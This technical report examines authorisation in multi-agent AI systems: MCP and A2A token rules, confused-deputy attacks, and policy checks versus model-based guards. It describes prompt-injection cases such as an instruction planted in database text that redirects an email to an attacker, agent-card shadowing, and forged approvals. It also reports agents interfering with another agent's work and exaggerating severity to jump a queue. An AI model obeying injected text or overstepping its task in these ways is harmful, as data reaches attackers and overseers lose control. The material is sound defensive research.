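The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and the agent or the application that hosts it is the client. If the company placed its statistics database behind an MCP server, hop 3 would run from the database agent to that server. MCP's *Authorization* page sets out the current rules, which date from 28 July 2026.

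A client that arrives without a token receives an error, status 401, with a pointer to a document that names the right authorisation server. The client then sends the user to that server to approve the access, and receives a token. The following rules apply from then on:

- The client must send the token with every HTTP request, even within one session.
- When asking for a token, the client must name the MCP server it intends to use it with.
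- The server must verify that the token's audience is the server itself.
- The server must not accept any other token or pass one on.

An invalid or expired token gets status 401, and a valid token with too little scope should get status 403 and a list of the scopes it lacks. The client can then ask for a broader token, so an agent can start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. Someone still has to decide whether to grant the request.

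When the MCP server calls another service, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbid it from forwarding the token it received and require it to use a separate one, issued by the other service's authorisation server. If the MCP server instead forwarded the database agent's token to the database, the database would have to accept tokens issued for the MCP server, which means giving up its own audience check. Anyone who obtained such a token could then go straight to the database, bypassing the MCP server and any rules it enforces.

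Just after the July revision was released, Dissanayaka (2026) described it in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* as tightening security by turning lessons from past failures into firm requirements. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, if an authorisation response names an issuer, the client must now compare it with the issuer it expected. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorisation server could trick the client into handing over a code from another.

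The audience rules are older. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, notes that clients have had to name the target service since June 2025, but that many implementations still omit both this step and the server's audience check. A company therefore has to test whether an MCP server verifies audiences, and can't assume it does because the specification requires it.

The bigger gap is that authorisation as a whole remains optional in MCP, as it was in the revision published by the Model Context Protocol (2025). A server can therefore comply with the protocol and still accept requests from anyone. The rules above bind only implementations that choose to support authorisation over HTTP. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment.

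MCP also doesn't require the delegation chain traced above. The standards listed on its authorisation page don't include token exchange or DPoP. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a vendor's analysis of the release candidate, concludes that agent identity, delegation, audit and per-request authorisation remain outside the specification. The rule that every request must carry a token doesn't provide per-request authorisation, because a valid token doesn't establish whether a particular query should run.

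### The Agent2Agent protocol

MCP connects agents to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another, including agents from different companies, so A2A would govern hops 2 and 6. Version 1.0.0 of A2A came out on 12 March 2026, according to AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication*.

The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the receiving agent to authenticate every incoming request, using methods that agent has declared in advance. The agent then applies its own policies, which may involve scopes, to decide what the caller may do. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, says the protocol deliberately omits built-in authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent infrastructure, stresses that A2A does require an authorisation check on every operation. Both descriptions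 are fair, because the protocol requires agents to check authorisation but doesn't define the rules they check against.

| Question | MCP, 28 July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a server demand credentials? | No, authorisation is optional | It must authenticate each request as its declared methods require |
| Must it verify the audience? | Yes, if it supports authorisation | The authentication rules contain no such duty |
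| May credentials pass from one party to the next? | A server must not pass on a token it received | Credentials for a task should travel directly, but parties may agree otherwise |
| Who decides what a caller may do? | The server, guided by scopes | The server, by its own policies |

The missing audience rule would matter at hop 6 if the email agent accepts any valid token from the company's authorisation server, because a token made for the database agent would also pass authentication there. A company that uses A2A can close this gap by adopting Bertocci's token layout, which makes the audience check compulsory, but A2A does not require that layout.

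A2A also lets an agent request a credential or a person's approval when it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one, a case that MCP handles through broader tokens. The agent puts the task into the AUTH_REQUIRED state and explains what it needs. If its client is another agent, that agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can answer. Ghumare (2026) emphasises in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that entering this state grants nothing by itself, and that agents must not assume that a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages. AGNTCY notes that the current draft still doesn't define the scope, lifetime or revocation of such credentials.

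The calling agent also needs evidence about the agent it is calling. A2A agents publish an agent card, a file that lists their abilities, address and accepted sign-in methods. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The orchestrator would then send the analyst's summary to the attacker. A card can carry a signature that exposes such changes, but a valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain key published the card, not that the organisation behind the key is trustworthy.

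### Three roles for the guard

A guard can help verify tokens as a gateway, an auditor or a model that reads tokens, and some of these options are much stronger than others.

A gateway stands in front of a service and runs the six checks in code before letting a request through. One gateway can enforce the same rules for many services, including MCP servers whose developers left out authorisation. It protects them only if they refuse every connection that bypasses it. Because of the ban on forwarding tokens, a gateway that acts as an MCP server for agents must obtain a separate token for each service behind it. The services should also verify what they receive from the gateway, because otherwise an attacker who takes it over gains access to all of them.

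An auditor leaves the checks to the services and confirms that they took place. Each service logs the token number, issuer, audience and outcome of every verification, and the auditor looks for tool calls that have no matching entry. The auditor can also send test requests with an expired token or one issued for another service, and raise an alarm if any succeed. Given WorkOS's remark about missing audience checks, such tests would probably find real faults. But an auditor that works from logs finds a missing check only afterwards, when the email may already have been sent.

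The weakest option is to show the token to a language model and ask whether it looks right. Verifying a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and reading a forged token doesn't expose it, because its fields can all be plausible. The model could call a verification function, but the function would then do the verification and the model would only add a chance of misreporting the result. An attacker can also put instructions in a token's fields, so showing the token to a model opens another route for prompt injection. Bertocci also forbids clients to inspect the tokens they carry, though the reason given is that the issuer may change the format at any time.

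A model can still use the facts in a token once code has verified them. The gateway can send the guard's model a statement that the request comes from analyst 417 through the email agent, with permission to send mail. The model can then assess whether the message suits the task without needing the token itself.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

The same holds for the agents that do the work. A language model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. If the database agent's context contains its token, an instruction hidden in a department name could cause the agent to include the token in its summary. The token would then reach the orchestrator at hop 5 and the email agent at hop 6, and leave the company at hop 7.

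Tokens in a model's context can leak without an attack, because the software around the model may store that context in logs, summarise it into memory or send it to an outside company that runs the model. Each extra copy of a bearer token is another opportunity for theft. The MCP security page warns that attackers who obtain stored, cached or logged tokens can make requests that appear legitimate.

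Ordinary code, rather than the model, should handle the token. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the query to run. The program around the model then looks up the right token, attaches it to the outgoing request and removes any credentials from the reply before passing it to the model. An injected instruction can't make the model reveal credentials it never received, but it can still make the agent misuse its permissions.

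The A2A specification applies the same idea between agents. Credentials for a task should go directly to the agent that needs them, over a secure channel, because every agent along the chain can see credentials placed in ordinary messages. If the parties agree to use messages anyway, the specification recommends binding each credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypting it so that only that agent can read it.

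Local MCP servers take credentials from their environment, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to print that environment into its own context. Running the server under a separate account would prevent this.

### What the standards leave open

Everything so far assumes that each agent has its own identity and a short-lived token. If the database agent and the email agent share one service account, the actor field holds the same name for both. The mail service then can't tell which of them called, and an administrator can't cut off one without stopping the other. If the email agent uses a fixed key from a configuration file instead of a token, anyone who steals the key can use it for months, and the key doesn't identify a user. The standards described here offer a replacement for both practices but can't ensure that anyone adopts it.

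The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, addressed these problems in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The foundation found existing standards workable for agents inside one organisation but much less adequate for agents that cross organisational borders or delegate to other agents. It recommended explicit delegation over letting agents pass as their users. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. NIST was proposing a project and asking for comments, so the paper contains more questions than answers about delegation and least privilege.

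Delegation over several hops is the least settled part. Token exchange can produce the chain in the table above, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that it has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain across successive exchanges. If the email agent belonged to another company, that company's authorisation server might drop the orchestrator from the record, and the mail service couldn't detect the omission. Their draft proposes six ways of handling the chain, which differ in how much each party discloses about earlier actors. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that there is also no consistent way to show what kind of entity an actor is. A service may want to apply stricter limits to an AI agent than to a human assistant, but the actor field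 alone doesn't distinguish them. Both documents are proposals that expire before the end of 2026 unless renewed.

Revocation is also unsolved. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. If the company cancels the analyst's first token after hop 1, the four tokens derived from it can stay valid, and the email agent may still send the message. An implementation can pass cancellations down the chain, but the standard doesn't define how, so a company whose agents come from several vendors has to arrange this with each vendor.

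## Why a valid token does not make an action permitted

A token can pass all six checks from the previous section and still accompany a request that nobody with authority wanted, because the checks can't establish why the program is making the request.

### Identity, credential, permission and purpose

At hop 7 of the statistics example, the email agent asks the mail service to send the summary. Four facts affect whether it should send the email, and each can be wrong even when the other three are right.

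| Fact | At hop 7 | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is acting, and for whom | The email agent, for the analyst | Two agents share an account, so the service can't tell them apart |
| Credential: the evidence of that identity | A signed token for the mail service | A thief presents a genuine token |
| Permission: what the rules allow | Sending mail for the analyst | The rules allow any recipient, although the task needs one |
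| Purpose: the task the permission was for | Sending the averages to one colleague | The agent sends them to a stranger |

The mail service can check the first three with the token and its own rules. It cannot check the purpose, because no field in the token records the task. The scope `mail:send` is the same whether the email agent is sending the analyst's report or following an instruction in a database row.

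Permissions tend to be wider than any one task. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, attributes this to organisations granting permissions by role and changing them slowly, while assigning tasks from hour to hour. If an engineer with access to every production system restarts another team's service without being asked, she has caused an incident, even though no software stopped her. Human organisations use review and convention to keep people within their assigned tasks, but an agent may not follow either.

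### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a component that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
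2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was.
3. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and let it overwrite the billing records.

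The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the write succeeded without anyone forging an identity or bypassing a check.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then programmers would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

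Hardy argued that the compiler acted for two parties and had no way to keep their authority separate. He also objected that one mechanism identified the file to write to while another authorised the write. His remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her own output file, but she couldn't give it one for BILL because she wouldn't have one.

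### Valid tokens, wrong recipient

In the statistics example, the recipient's address corresponds to Hardy's file name. Suppose an attacker has filled a department-name field with an instruction to send the summary to an outside address.

1. The analyst asks for the averages and names her colleague as the recipient. Her token is valid for the orchestrator.
2. The database agent presents a valid token to the database, which returns the rows, including the planted one.
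3. The database agent copies the instruction into its summary. The orchestrator follows it and gives the email agent the attacker's address.
4. The email agent obtains its usual token for the mail service.
5. The mail service verifies the token and sends the email to the attacker.

All five tokens in the chain are valid, and the mail service's log accurately shows that the email agent sent a report for the analyst. The token gave the agent authority to send the report, but the address came from text, so verifying the token did not verify the address.

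*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user lets an orchestrator summarise invoices and a hostile message leads a finance agent to make a payment. The orchestrator also fails to pass on the user's read-only limit. Narrower tokens at each exchange would prevent the payment but not the misdirected email, because the analyst's task requires permission to send mail.

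Definitions of the confused deputy differ on whether they cover the misdirected email. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent has permission to access a resource but the user does not. The paper's example is a user who asks for all employee salaries, which only the agent may read. A database can stop that attack by checking the rights of the token's subject instead of the agent's. The misdirected email doesn't meet this definition because the analyst is allowed to send mail. The party without permission is the attacker, who appears in no token. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is worded more broadly and covers both cases: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

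Agents are easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the attack relies on the receiving agent treating an upstream request as authorised, and that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable".

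David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strictly applying this rule to the statistics example would stop the attack, but it would probably stop the legitimate task too. Ordinary users can write department names, so the system would lose the right to send mail for the analyst once it read them. A workable version would have to fix the recipient before any agent reads the database.

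### What narrower permissions prevent

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much harm a valid but broad token allows. He gave five small open models tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with hostile instructions in the content they retrieved. After a model had read the instructions and chosen its next action, he sent the same request to the service under four kinds of authorisation. Any difference in outcome therefore came from the authorisation, not from the model choosing differently.

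The broad token had a valid signature, audience, subject and expiry, but no limit on actions or resources. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, and the service executed 1,649 of them under the broad token. The rest failed for other reasons. The service executed no actions outside the task under tokens limited to the task's actions and resources, so adding proof of possession or an external policy engine couldn't reduce the number further. No version refused a request that the task permitted.

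Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero. The models were as compromised as before, and only the effect of their choices changed. He supplied the limits himself for each of the 128 scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could write them correctly for its own tasks. In an earlier trial, a model made a legitimate payment twice, and the limits permitted both payments.

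### The four-agent experiment

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an attacker corrupts the agent whose job is to approve actions. Their system has four roles:

- The Supervisor passes each task to the other agents in a fixed order. It is ordinary code and never calls a model.
- The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
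- The Validator reviews the task and the summary, then approves or rejects the action.
- The Executor carries out approved actions on a database containing the headers of 1,000 real emails from Enron, a collapsed US energy company.

The Researcher and Validator both run on Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks covering 13 types of action and labelled 36 as safe and 24 as unsafe. They ran each task with three random seeds, for a total of 180 trials per combination of attack and defence.

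As a defence, the Executor carries out an action only if it passes two checks. First, the approval must come with a signed, single-use token tied to one task. The Executor then consults what the paper calls a policy oracle, ordinary code that independently checks whether the action is permitted.

In an attack that Safin and colleagues call memory poisoning, a hostile routine replaces the Validator and approves every task without consulting the model. The routine also holds the signing secret, so it can produce valid tokens. In a second attack, agent hijacking, which is a form of indirect prompt injection, the Researcher retrieves a document that claims another party has already approved the action. The Validator reads the Researcher's summary without learning where the claim came from.

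The paper uses two measures to separate a corrupted review from a harmful result:

- The Unsafe Action Rate is the number of unsafe tasks that reach execution, divided by all unsafe tasks.
- The Judgment Bypass Rate is the number of attacked unsafe tasks in which the Validator's genuine review was skipped or overridden, divided by all attacked unsafe tasks.

If an attacker got the Validator to approve 12 of the 24 unsafe tasks and the Executor refused 9 of those 12, the Judgment Bypass Rate would be 50% and the Unsafe Action Rate 12.5%.

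| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe Action Rate | Judgment Bypass Rate | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hostile Validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The hostile Validator approved every unsafe task. All of them were executed with the checks off, and none with the checks on. The set-up guarantees the 100% bypass rate, because the hostile routine never performs a review. The test therefore simulates an attacker who has completely taken over the reviewing agent, which is a harsher condition than having an attacker try to persuade it.

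### Which check stopped the attack

Safin and colleagues then tested the two parts of the defence separately, again with an attacker who held the signing secret. With only the token check, every unsafe task went through, and the results were the same as with no defence. With only the policy check, no unsafe task went through, and the results were the same as with both checks. They write that a signature establishes a token's origin but does not give permission for the action.

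The token check failed because the attacker could sign anything. The system signs tokens with HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and verify a signature, so any component that can verify a token can also forge one. In the design from the previous section, only the authorisation server holds the private key, so taking over an agent would not let an attacker sign tokens. But a hijacked agent that can request genuine tokens has little need to forge them. The email agent in the misdirected-email case obtained its token in the normal way.

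Against an attacker without the secret, tokens should still prevent forged approvals and stop anyone from using an approval twice or for another task. Safin and colleagues did not test that attacker. They ran the comparison with a single seed and 60 trials per condition. More seeds would probably change little, because the hostile routine approves everything and fixed code makes the decision.

A more serious doubt is whether the policy can recognise an unsafe action. In the main experiment, the policy copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used for grading, so the 0% Unsafe Action Rate shows only that the Executor obeys its policy. They therefore repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels. The rate was again 0% for both attacks. However, the same research group wrote the tasks and the list, and the list agreed with the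 labels on all 60 tasks, so a working Executor had to score 0%.

A company would have to write such a policy for requests it hasn't seen, and the level of detail would affect which requests the policy blocks. The hand-written policy receives only the proposed action and the resources it would touch. In the statistics example, a policy that lets the email agent use the mail service would allow the email to the attacker. The policy can refuse that email only if it treats the recipient's address as part of the resource.

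### Forged approvals and the observer

The forged approval in a document never led to an unsafe action, even with the checks off. The Validator treated the claim as suspicious, but it also rejected many legitimate tasks that came with the same claim. With the checks on, it blocked 49.1% of these tasks, or about 18 of the 36 in each run, so an attacker could have used the forged approval to disrupt the company's work.

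The token and policy checks can't help with this, because they can refuse actions the Validator has approved but can't approve actions it has rejected. They therefore can't have caused the lower block rate with the checks on, which was 49.1% compared with 59.3% without them. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the Validator's judgement. The 95% interval for the 49.1% runs from 28.1% to 70.0%, so the figure is only precise enough to report as "about half".

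To recover the legitimate tasks, Safin and colleagues placed an observer agent between the Researcher and the Validator. The observer is another call to the same model, instructed to look for claims that someone has already approved the task or that further oversight is unnecessary, and for statements that present authority or confidence as settled fact. It deletes these and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged.

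| Measure, under the forged-approval attack | Without observer | With observer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 50.9% | 92.6% |
| Unsafe Action Rate | 0% | 0% |
| Judgment Bypass Rate | 0% | 4.2% |

The observer removed the forged claim in 97.2% of attacked trials, and the number of legitimate tasks blocked per run fell from about 18 to fewer than 3. The paper gives no block rate for the Validator on clean documents, so some of the remaining blocks may be unrelated to the attack.

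Safin and colleagues call the observer a utility component and not a security control. It can't approve or block anything, and it doesn't assess whether the task is safe. The Unsafe Action Rate was already zero before they added the observer, so it had no unsafe actions to prevent. The policy check never reads retrieved text, so it would still protect the system even if the observer missed every forged claim.

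A further reason is the 4.2% bypass rate, which amounts to three wrongly approved unsafe tasks out of 72 across the three runs. Safin and colleagues suggest that the obvious forgery had made the Validator more likely to reject any task, and that once it was removed, the Validator judged tasks on their content and occasionally made mistakes. The policy check stopped all three tasks. Without that check, adding the observer would have made the outcome slightly less safe.

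The observer's detection rate probably wouldn't hold against a careful attacker. In a separate test on 60 clean and 60 attacked summaries, it gave every clean one an injection score of 0 and every attacked one a score of 1. Safin and colleagues attribute this perfect separation to how conspicuous their forged approvals were, and warn against assuming the same result for attackers who adapt. A subtler claim might get past both the observer and the Validator. All the results come from one system design and one model, and another model might be more or less likely to accept a forged approval.

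### Tying permission to a purpose

A permission system can include the purpose in the grant. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, written in ordinary code, that applies Hardy's remedy to agents. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many more times it may delegate. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one. If a user cancels the task, the monitor also cancels every grant derived from that task, which token exchange doesn't guarantee.

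In the statistics example, the email agent's grant would allow it to send department averages only to the colleague's address, so the monitor would refuse an email to the attacker's address. But the software must take the colleague's address from the analyst's request at hop 1. If a model filled in the grant after reading the database, the attacker could get their own address into the grant.

Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacked workflows on a small open model, with several rounds of conversation between agents. The monitor reduced the number that leaked data from 38 to 9, and all 45 harmless workflows finished. The stated purpose contributes less to this result than its name suggests, because it is a text label, such as "contract summary/format", and an agent can attach a permitted label to an action that serves something else. When the researchers tried attacks of this kind, the limits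 on data and destinations stopped them.

All nine leaks came from code reviews, in which the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. The monitor never reads the content of a message, so it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, and it must allow both or refuse both. In a related test, a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five harmless tasks.

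The monitor's protection also depends on the grants it receives. When the researchers added one outside address to the grants "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they came from tasks that the user had already cancelled.

Kanchi found a different remaining problem in simulations with no attacker. Two agents each had to resolve one security incident before a deadline, and their shared role let either agent change both incidents. When rewards set them against each other, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. A check that confined each agent to its own incident ended the interference and the missed deadlines.

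Even so, some agents in the defended runs exaggerated the severity of their own incident to jump the queue. They had permission to set that field and it belonged to their task, so a check on resources had no grounds to refuse the change. When a model did the checking instead, one such exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. The model had judged requests by which incident they named, not by the effect they would have.

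A better-behaved model would reduce the need for such checks, but Kanchi's results suggest that relying on one is risky. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs. Their stated reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose incident it was. A model that refrains because an action seems unkind may still take an unauthorised action that looks helpful. These are small simulations by a single researcher, and Kanchi notes that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test.

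### Guidance from six national agencies

National cyber agencies now treat the confused deputy as a practical risk. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian centre, ASD's ACSC, publishes the full text as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

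The guidance uses a procurement agent to illustrate the problem. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

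Another scenario is closer to Hardy's compiler. An agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that holds such rights.

The main remedy in the guidance is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The agencies recommend several measures that bear on a guard:

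- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.
- Check identity and authorisation for every request at a central policy decision point, without relying on old "allow" decisions.
- Have a second agent validate new tasks against policy before execution.
- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, never the agent.

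The guidance reports no tests of these measures and doesn't rank the second agent against the policy decision point. Safin and colleagues' results suggest that security should depend on the policy check rather than the second agent, since their reviewing agent was useless once an attacker controlled it. The agencies don't expect the measures to make agents safe for every job, and they advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out the statistics system as long as its database agent can reach individual salaries.

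## Which checks need a model's judgement and which can be fixed rules

The six agencies recommend both a central policy decision point and a second agent that validates new tasks. Ordinary code can run the first, while the second relies on a language model's judgement. Anyone who builds both has to decide which checks each one handles. A model's approval should arguably never be enough on its own to grant access.

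### The argument against a model as access checker

1. The text that a model reads can influence its verdict.
2. An access boundary must hold for every input an attacker can send.
3. Therefore, an access boundary must not rest on a model's verdict.

The argument has a small gap. Its conclusion follows only if some text the attacker can supply would turn a refusal into an approval, and the first premise doesn't establish that. Nobody can prove that such text exists for every model, but nobody can rule it out either, and the second premise requires ruling it out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in terms of risk-averse companies, which need to know whether they can rule an action out and gain little from knowing how an agent usually behaves.

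The best objection to the first premise is that a developer can keep hostile text away from the model. AlignmentCheck partly does this by not reading tool results, and a gateway could go further and give the model only verified facts. However, the guard still has to read the proposed action, whose arguments an attacker may have influenced. An email body or a file name can contain a sentence addressed to the guard. If the developer removes all free text and leaves only an identity, a tool name, an amount and an address, a few lines of code can check those fields against a rule, and a model adds little.

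Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, grants that removing the randomness from a model's output may make it give the same verdict every time it gets the same input. But the model learned in training where to draw the line between allowed and forbidden, and it can still wrongly allow hostile input.

One objection to the second premise is that no real boundary meets the standard. Code has bugs, administrators grant the wrong permissions, and employees fall for fraud, so a model should be acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than the person who would otherwise approve requests. This is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and occur at random. But attackers choose their inputs and repeat whatever works. Even if each attempt had only an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the model, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. A faulty rule also lets attackers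 through, but an engineer can find the fault by reading the rule and then work out which inputs the correction covers. An engineer who retrains a model can't be sure which inputs the retraining has fixed.

This conclusion rules out relying on a model to grant access, but a model can still refuse or escalate a request that the rules allow. An attacker who fools the model then gains only what the rules already permit. In the four-agent experiment, for example, the policy check stopped every unsafe action after the attacker had replaced the reviewer. The remaining risk is that the attacker tricks the model into refusing legitimate requests.

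### Policies that turn on meaning

The opposing argument is that fixed rules can't enforce policies such as "share only what the recipient needs", because two requests with identical fields can deserve different answers. Code can compare an address with a list, but it can't work out whether a colleague planning next year's hiring needs average salaries or only headcounts.

A developer can replace such a policy with one that code can test. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline policy that tells an agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest that a developer could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but a customer who writes "I want something for the six hours I lost" would get nothing. The company would be enforcing a different policy from the one it wrote,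 which is easier to program but serves customers less well.

This is a good argument for using models somewhere in the system, but not for using one as the access checker, because a model can be the only available way to judge a question and still be vulnerable to attack. The argument does show that a developer must sort the checks before choosing how to run them.

### Four properties and what it takes to check them

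*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* offers a way to sort these checks. It calls an action secure only if four properties all hold. The table applies them to the email agent's request at hop 7 of the statistics example.

| Property | Question at hop 7 | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Does the run as a whole still serve a permitted task? | Usually a model, because the answer depends on what the analyst meant |
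| Action alignment | Does sending this particular email serve that task? | A model, except where the task fixes an exact value, such as an address |
| Source authorisation | Did the instruction behind this email come from an authenticated party? | Code, if the software has recorded where each value came from |
| Data isolation | May these figures go to this recipient? | Code, given the origin of the data and a table of permitted flows |

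The framework describes the facts that each check needs as the outputs of ideal functions, which real systems can only approximate. A language model can estimate whether an action serves a task, but according to the paper, such judgements may not be consistent or robust against hostile inputs. Tracing which piece of text caused a model to act is an unsolved problem.

Data isolation is the closest of the four to ordinary access control. The permission table lists the allowed pairs of source and destination, and code refuses any flow whose pair isn't listed. The difficulty is knowing the source, because once a model has summarised several tables, the software has to treat the summary as if it may contain anything the model read.

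Source authorisation is harder to define, because users sometimes want an agent to follow outside instructions. Someone who asks an agent to cook from a web page expects it to follow "bake at 350°F". The framework therefore allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task. But its formula already requires every action to serve the task, so the exception always applies and the source check adds nothing. In the paper's own example, an instruction on a recipe page specifies which payment card a shopping agent should use. The paper classes this as a violation, but the formula would allow it because the purchase serves the user's task.

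A developer can repair this by dropping the exception for sensitive values. The check then becomes a fixed rule that the payment card or the recipient's address must come from the user, however well the action seems to suit the task.

Judging alignment is still worthwhile. The framework cites AgentDojo results in which an injection detector cut attack success by 86% and a filter that limits the agent to relevant tools cut it by 88%. Defences that only marked outside text or repeated the user's request cut it by at most 28%. However, the detector also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

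The framework covers one agent acting for one user. It doesn't specify what conditions must be met when an orchestrator delegates to an email agent, so a multi-agent system also needs rules about who may act for whom.

### GuardAgent and ShieldAgent

GuardAgent tries to combine a model's reading of a policy with the precision of code. It works in five steps:

1. The operator writes a guard request in ordinary language, for example a list of the databases that each staff role may read, and describes the agent to be protected.
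2. For each user question, GuardAgent receives the question, the user's role and a log of what the protected agent proposes to do.
3. A language model writes a plan, using the most similar past cases as examples. The plan is to find what the role may read, find what the agent wants to read, and compare the two.
4. The model turns the plan into a short program, built from functions that the operator has supplied.
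5. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, which allows or denies the action and gives the reason. If the program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to fix it.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on questions about intensive-care records. Each of the 316 examples pairs a question with one of three roles (physician, nursing or general administration), and 162 of them should be refused. Clinicians and ChatGPT jointly decided what each role may read. Everything in the table runs on GPT-4 except Llama Guard, which uses its own model. The error counts were calculated from the published rates.

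| Method | Accuracy | Forbidden requests allowed (of 162) | Permitted requests refused (of 154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 as judge, without code | 97.5% | 0 | 8 |
| Access rules in the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 15 | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 157 | 0 |

Llama Guard, trained to recognise harmful content, did no better than guessing. The paper's name for the third method, "hardcoded safety rules", is misleading because the researchers wrote the rules into the medical agent's instructions and relied on the agent to apply them while doing its main job. The 81.0% therefore does not measure how well rules enforced in code would perform.

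GuardAgent has the highest accuracy, but the plain GPT-4 judge did better on forbidden requests, which matter most for an access boundary. GuardAgent's generated code has a clearer advantage with weaker models. With Llama 3 70B, GuardAgent allowed 5 forbidden requests and the plain judge allowed 18. In one case, a judge added the diagnosis database to the list of those open to nurses because a nurse's question required it. Generated code that compares two lists doesn't make that kind of mistake. On a second test, with rules for web agents such as refusing car hire to users without a driving licence, GuardAgent with GPT-4 missed 20 of 100 forbidden actions.

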